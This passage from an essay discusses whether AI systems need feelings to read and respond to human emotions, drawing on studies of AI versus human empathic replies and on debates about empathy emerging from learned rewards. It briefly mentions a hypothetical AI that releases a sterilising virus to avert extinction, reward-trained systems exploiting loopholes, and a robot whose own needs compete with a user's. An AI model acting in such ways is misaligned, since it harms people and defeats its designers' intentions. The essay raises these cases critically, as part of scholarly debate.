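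Of the model's errors, those in economic games are the most likely to come from a lack of experience. In one of Park and colleagues' games, participants could keep their money or put it in a shared pot, which returned only 50 cents to them for each dollar they put in. They put in 74% on average, while the model given their interviews and survey answers predicted 56%. Perhaps someone who has felt selfish for keeping money would have guessed higher.

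But data from other people can help correct the average prediction. When the researchers trained a different model on other participants' choices, it overestimated people's generosity instead of their selfishness. It came closer to people's choices overall, but predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. Predicting who would give more than others was harder. Within each game, predictions from the model given interviews and survey answers had an average correlation of only 0.11 with people's choices, compared with 0.44 between those choices and the ones the same people made two weeks later.

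Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves rather than how they behave when money is at stake, and that records of behaviour might help. They tested the model against participants' later choices and statistical predictions, but not against people who had read the same interviews. A human reader might know how uncomfortable it feels to keep the money and still be unable to tell from a two-hour interview about someone's life whether that person would keep it.

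## Whether an interpreter has to feel what it interprets

Suppose a machine correctly predicts that the woman whose father has died feels relieved, and writes a reply that suits her. Many people would still say that something is missing, because the machine felt no relief or sorrow. They might think that a machine without feelings will eventually misread her. They might accept that it can read her well but doubt that it has any reason to use what it knows for her benefit. Or they might think that she wants someone to feel with her, which a machine without feelings can't do, however good its reply is.

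These are claims about accuracy, caring and being understood, and researchers divide empathy in a similar way. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone thinks or feels), affective empathy (having feelings linked to the other person's) and motivated empathy (wanting the other person to do well). They argue that different jobs need different combinations. A program that answers medical questions online has to leave patients willing to follow the advice and ask again. A robot that reminds an old man to take his pills has to suit his particular needs. A program that provides therapy may have to make patients feel cared for, and some writers think this requires the program to have real feelings.

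### Empathy in medicine

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI is impossible, immoral or both. The paper defines clinical empathy as imagining, guided by emotion, what a moment such as a cancer diagnosis feels like to a particular patient, and says it has three medical benefits. First, patients tell more to doctors who seem emotionally attuned to them. For example, a patient might say anxiously that her headache kept coming back, then wait to see whether the doctor notices her anxiety before she says more. Second, patients trust doctors who seem worried when there is reason to worry, and trust makes them more likely to follow treatment, which they otherwise fail to do about half the time. Third, cancer patients who sense empathy when they hear the diagnosis cope better and look for treatment and support groups more actively.

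The first benefit connects feeling to accuracy indirectly. If patients hold back from a machine that seems indifferent, it will have less information to interpret. A patient might not mention, for example, whether her exhaustion came before or after her depression. But *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people often disclose more to virtual agents than to other people, because they worry less about being judged. Both could be true, since a patient might tell a machine how much he drinks but discuss his fear of dying only with a doctor who looks concerned.

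Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy, and they do not claim that a machine without feelings must misread people. They also say that their argument does not depend on qualia, since the person giving empathy needs no particular felt state. In their view, attending to one's own state can even be counterproductive when the patient is the one who matters.

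Montemayor and colleagues take one of their reasons for calling empathic AI impossible from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People don't conclude that they are sad from noticing that their head is hanging. Since people don't learn about their own feelings by matching them to outward signs, Montemayor and colleagues argue, they don't read other people's feelings that way either. They resonate with the other person, and this guides what they imagine. The paper claims that AI systems can only infer feelings by such matching. This seems wrong about language models, because a model that has learned from text how people react to a death doesn't compare a mourner's expressions with inner states of its own. And even if a machine does reach its answer differently from a person, that doesn't make the answer wrong.

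They also argue that an AI system has no intention to help, so it attends to a patient's needs only by accident. "Accident" is an odd word for a system that is right about most new patients and gives lower probabilities when it is more likely to be wrong. But they are right that accuracy alone gives a system no reason to help anyone.

Montemayor and colleagues object on moral grounds that a patient with dementia might believe the machine really cares about him, which would be deception. Even if patients know they are talking to a machine, they may come to expect less empathy from people, and hospitals short of money would have an excuse to provide less. The researchers don't object to a program that helps people reflect on their feelings, like a smart journal, as long as nobody calls it empathy.

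Others think they set the standard too high. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), a plan for a review of the research, points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which a machine could plausibly do. The evidence for the three benefits doesn't settle the matter, because it is about how attentive human doctors seem to their patients. It supports the claim that patients need to feel that someone understands them, but it can't show whether a machine that seemed equally attentive would help them as much.

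### Wanting a person to reply

The psychologist Anat Perry thinks people have good reasons to want empathy from other people. She told Nautilus, in *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you*, that chatbots can take another person's perspective and signal that they want to help, but are faking it when they say they share someone's pain. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), she argued that human empathy is valuable partly because the effort it takes shows recipients that they matter. Her *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that empathy from a person changes what the recipient expects of that person in future.

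Automation could weaken the signal. Suppose the woman thinks a friend is as likely as not to help her through the coming months. Suppose also that 60% of friends who will help send a long letter of condolence, compared with 15% of those who won't. If she gets a long letter, the odds that this friend will help rise from even to 4 to 1. Now suppose anyone can have a machine write the letter in a few seconds, and 90% of both groups send one. The same letter would then leave the odds even.

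On this account, her friend's feelings matter partly because they indicate what the friend will do next. If a machine felt real sorrow for a million people at once without giving anything up, that sorrow still would not indicate much about what the machine would do next month.

Researchers have tested whether people value a reply less when they think a machine wrote it. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry, her student Matan Rubin and their colleagues ran nine studies with over 6,000 participants. In one experiment, they asked 1,000 people to describe a recent emotional experience and told half that ChatGPT would reply and half that a person would, but AI generated all the replies. Across the studies, people found replies more supportive and caring if they believed a person had written them. ScienceBlog reports that some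 would wait days or even weeks for a person's reply rather than get one from AI immediately.

Labeling the replies as human did not make them any more accurate about people's feelings, so the difference must come from what people believed about the source. This supports the claim about being understood, but neither supports nor undermines the claim about accuracy.

Machines tend to do better when the replies differ as well as the labels. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were facing, then sent each of them a reply from a person or from AI, with a label that was sometimes false. Recipients rated the AI's replies higher on every measure, including accuracy and how well understood they felt, but gave lower ratings when a reply was labelled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and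 Inzlicht, 2025) reports that these two effects cancelled out when the labels were true, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

In daily life, people also choose whom to turn to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a human reply and one from ChatGPT-4o, both truthfully labelled. They rated each reply they received on qualities such as how cared for it made them feel. The last column shows how many points higher they rated the AI's replies, overall in the first study (on a seven-point scale) and for feeling heard in the others.

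| Situations and human repliers | Participants | Chose the human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering, research assistants | 152 adults | 57% | 0.89 |
| Imagined suffering, research assistants | 196 students | 58% | 0.84 |
| Imagined good and bad events, replies selected for quality | 195 students | 62% | 0.21 |
| Participants' own experiences, online strangers | 148 adults | 58% | 0.26 |

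People chose human replies somewhat more often but gave the AI's replies higher ratings. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller in the third study, where trained crisis responders wrote some of the human replies, so much of its lead in the first two may reflect how ordinary the research assistants' replies were. None of the human repliers knew the participants, and the woman would presumably feel differently about a letter from her oldest friend. Wenger and colleagues also found that the AI's replies did not reliably feel more authentic than high-quality human replies or make people feel more connected to the replier.

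Their results for effort only partly fit Perry's account. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort made people feel more heard, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Perhaps they answered as if the AI were a person, or took a long and careful reply as a sign of hard work.

People also differ a good deal. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for stress, one user found the "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought a message was kind despite knowing that a program had written it. Some people seem to want a human to understand them, but not every good reply requires that.

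Ratings are also a limited measure of whether a reply helped. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for research on patients' health, missed diagnoses and bad advice, not only on whether replies sound empathic.

Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether it really empathises. Human empathy has well-known faults. People avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of empathising, feel more for members of their own group and will treat others unfairly to benefit someone they feel for. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic experiments, they saw none of these tendencies. Their tests were informal and the system is now old, so this is weak evidence that machines in general are fair. But the human faults they list are a reason to doubt that an interpreter with feelings is always better.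 For example, a doctor who has grown fond of one patient may judge that patient's needs well and still neglect the next patient.

They also expect unlimited empathy to cause problems. Someone who gets constant sympathy from a machine may lose patience with friends who are sometimes tired or critical. And a machine that supports everyone unconditionally might reassure a man who wants to exploit his wife, when a friend would tell him not to.

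### Caring about the result

An interpreter can know exactly what would hurt someone and not care. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, argue that an AI system needs empathy to make moral decisions, and write that "All machines by default are psychopaths". They imagine an AI that calculates a 60% chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing at its current rate. To prevent this, the AI releases a virus that will infect everyone and sterilise half of them. Most people would be appalled, and Gonier and colleagues think they would react this way because they imagined the effect on themselves and their families, without using any theory of ethics.

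That may well be how people would reach their verdict, but the machine could have predicted it from the millions of descriptions of what it is like to want children and be unable to have them. The machine in the story either doesn't use this information or gives it too little weight, and designers might correct that without making it feel anything. Gonier and colleagues themselves call cognitive empathy crucial "at the very least". They also suspect that the only practical way to recognise empathy in a machine is to test what it does, and a machine without feelings might pass such a test.

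The comparison with psychopaths may also be misleading, because a psychopath has goals of his own and a machine may have none. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces goals and feelings to a living body's need to constantly rebuild itself to survive. Things are good or bad for the body depending on whether they help or hinder that rebuilding. Evolution has given animals internal warnings that act before the damage is done. For example, an animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out before any poison can harm it. Language models have no body to maintain. They produce text for people and take their goals from what users ask, so in Heylighen's view they have neither feelings nor a drive to dominate anyone. But they do absorb human values from the text they learn from.

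If Heylighen is right, a machine could act on human values without having feelings, though it would depend on people to supply the values. He argues that people find it obvious that nobody likes to be cold, hungry or left out, while a machine needs criteria for treating others well. His claim that goals come only from users is less convincing. He also explains that systems trained with rewards sometimes find loopholes that earn the reward without doing what the designers intended. They do this without a user asking for it and without needing a body.

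### Empathy by default

Some researchers think that caring about others might develop without anyone designing it. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, starts from the fact that a learning creature can't experience every situation. It has to estimate how rewarding a new situation would be from those it has experienced, using its internal representation of the new one. If it represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" similarly, an estimate learned from its own pain will partly carry over to hers. It will then treat her pain as bad, even though its rewards are entirely selfish.

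Millidge argues that the overlap is likely because a creature that kept separate versions of every concept for itself and for others would need about twice as much storage and data. His theory predicts that creatures feel more for those who resemble them, as people generally do. It also predicts some empathy in all mammals, and he cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock.

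Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon remove the effect. Tofu and feta look alike, and a child who loves tofu might have high hopes for her first piece of feta. Once she has tasted it, her feelings about tofu stop affecting her feelings about feta. Similarly, Byrnes eating tofu has a lot in common with his friend Ahmed eating tofu, but Byrnes's stomach fills only when he eats it himself, and his brain can easily learn the difference.

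Suppose a baby gets a reward of 10 when someone hugs him, and at first expects a reward of 8 when he sees another child get a hug, because the two situations are similar. Seeing the other child's hug brings him no reward. If he corrects half of the error each time, his estimate falls to 4, then 2, and reaches 0.25 after five hugs. For his concern for other children to last, something has to stop this correction. Byrnes accepts that evolution may have built such a mechanism into people, but in that case empathy does not result from learning alone.

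One reader suggested that the correction might never happen if other people's well-being really does predict one's own, as parents' well-being does for a dependent child. Byrnes replied that people drop other childhood habits once they stop being useful. For example, he wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he drove without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. This seems a good reply, and the rats aren't evidence against it, since they may have an evolved mechanism too.

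Neither writer thinks caring is necessary for accuracy. Millidge expects any sufficiently powerful learning system to model other minds because this improves its predictions, and he notes that such a system could simulate a person perfectly and feel nothing at her distress. Byrnes agrees that people simulate each other by default but denies that this makes them kind. Another reader gave the everyday example of turning a strategy game around at the last minute, when he imagines his opponent's dismay in order to enjoy it.

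The dispute also matters less for a machine without rewards or pains because, like Armstrong's agent with the silent reward channel, it would have no response of its own to extend to the woman.

### Machines with bodily needs

A designer could try to give a machine feelings of its own. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials and having them keep their condition within safe limits, as a body regulates its temperature. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, which they thought might give it something equivalent to feelings. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues warned that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on understanding and displaying emotion, and that leaving out feeling could produce sociopathic machines. They wanted machines that are themselves vulnerable and can base empathy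 on that vulnerability.

One simple way to program such needs is to give the robot a discomfort score,

D = Σ w(i) × [ x(i) − x\*(i) ]²,

where x(i) is the current level of something the robot has to regulate, x\*(i) is its best level and w(i) is how much it matters. Suppose the robot's battery is best at 80% and its motor at 30 degrees, and both weights are 1. With the battery at 60% and the motor at 40 degrees, its discomfort is 20² + 10² = 500. If the motor cools to 30 degrees, discomfort falls to 400, and the robot gets a reward of 100 for whatever it did to cool down.

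This formula doesn't show that the robot feels anything. The main objection to relying on its feelings, if it has any, is that they need not resemble human ones, so they could mislead it. A robot whose motor overheats easily would be most comfortable in a cold room and might set the woman's heating accordingly. Electricity would never become sickening to it the way a rich sauce does to her. If its makers could restore it from a backup after an accident, it might represent the loss of another robot as a brief inconvenience, which would badly mislead it when writing to someone whose father has died. A neighbour who projects her own tastes onto the woman makes the same kind of mistake, but the two have much more in common. Millidge also points out that an AI spread across a data centre would live very differently from a creature with one body and a brain that nobody can copy.

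A defender can reply that the robot doesn't have to assume the woman's responses match its own. Suppose it rates its comfort in rooms at 10, 18 and 26 degrees as 9, 6 and 3, and she rates the same rooms 2, 5 and 8. Each of her ratings is 11 minus the robot's. Once the robot has learned this, its own comfort is a useful guide to hers, even though the two run in opposite directions. It might even help with a temperature she has never rated.

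The reply works only if the robot's responses vary in step with the woman's. If the robot gives every death the same low rating, no adjustment can distinguish losing a father from losing a distant cousin. The robot also had to get the woman's ratings from her to make the adjustment, and a machine without feelings could have used the same three ratings to predict that she likes warmer rooms. So a robot with feelings would still need outside information, partly to learn when to disregard its own responses.

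Man, Damasio and Christov-Moore could answer that the feelings are meant to motivate the robot, and that it can learn from people what they feel. That is a better reason to build feelings into a robot. But a robot with its own needs has a reason to look after itself, and on a night when its battery is low, its needs would compete with the woman's. Heylighen thinks language models are safer than many people fear because they have no such drive. And if Byrnes is right, the robot's concern for its own battery would not turn into concern for her unless its designers built in something to connect the two.
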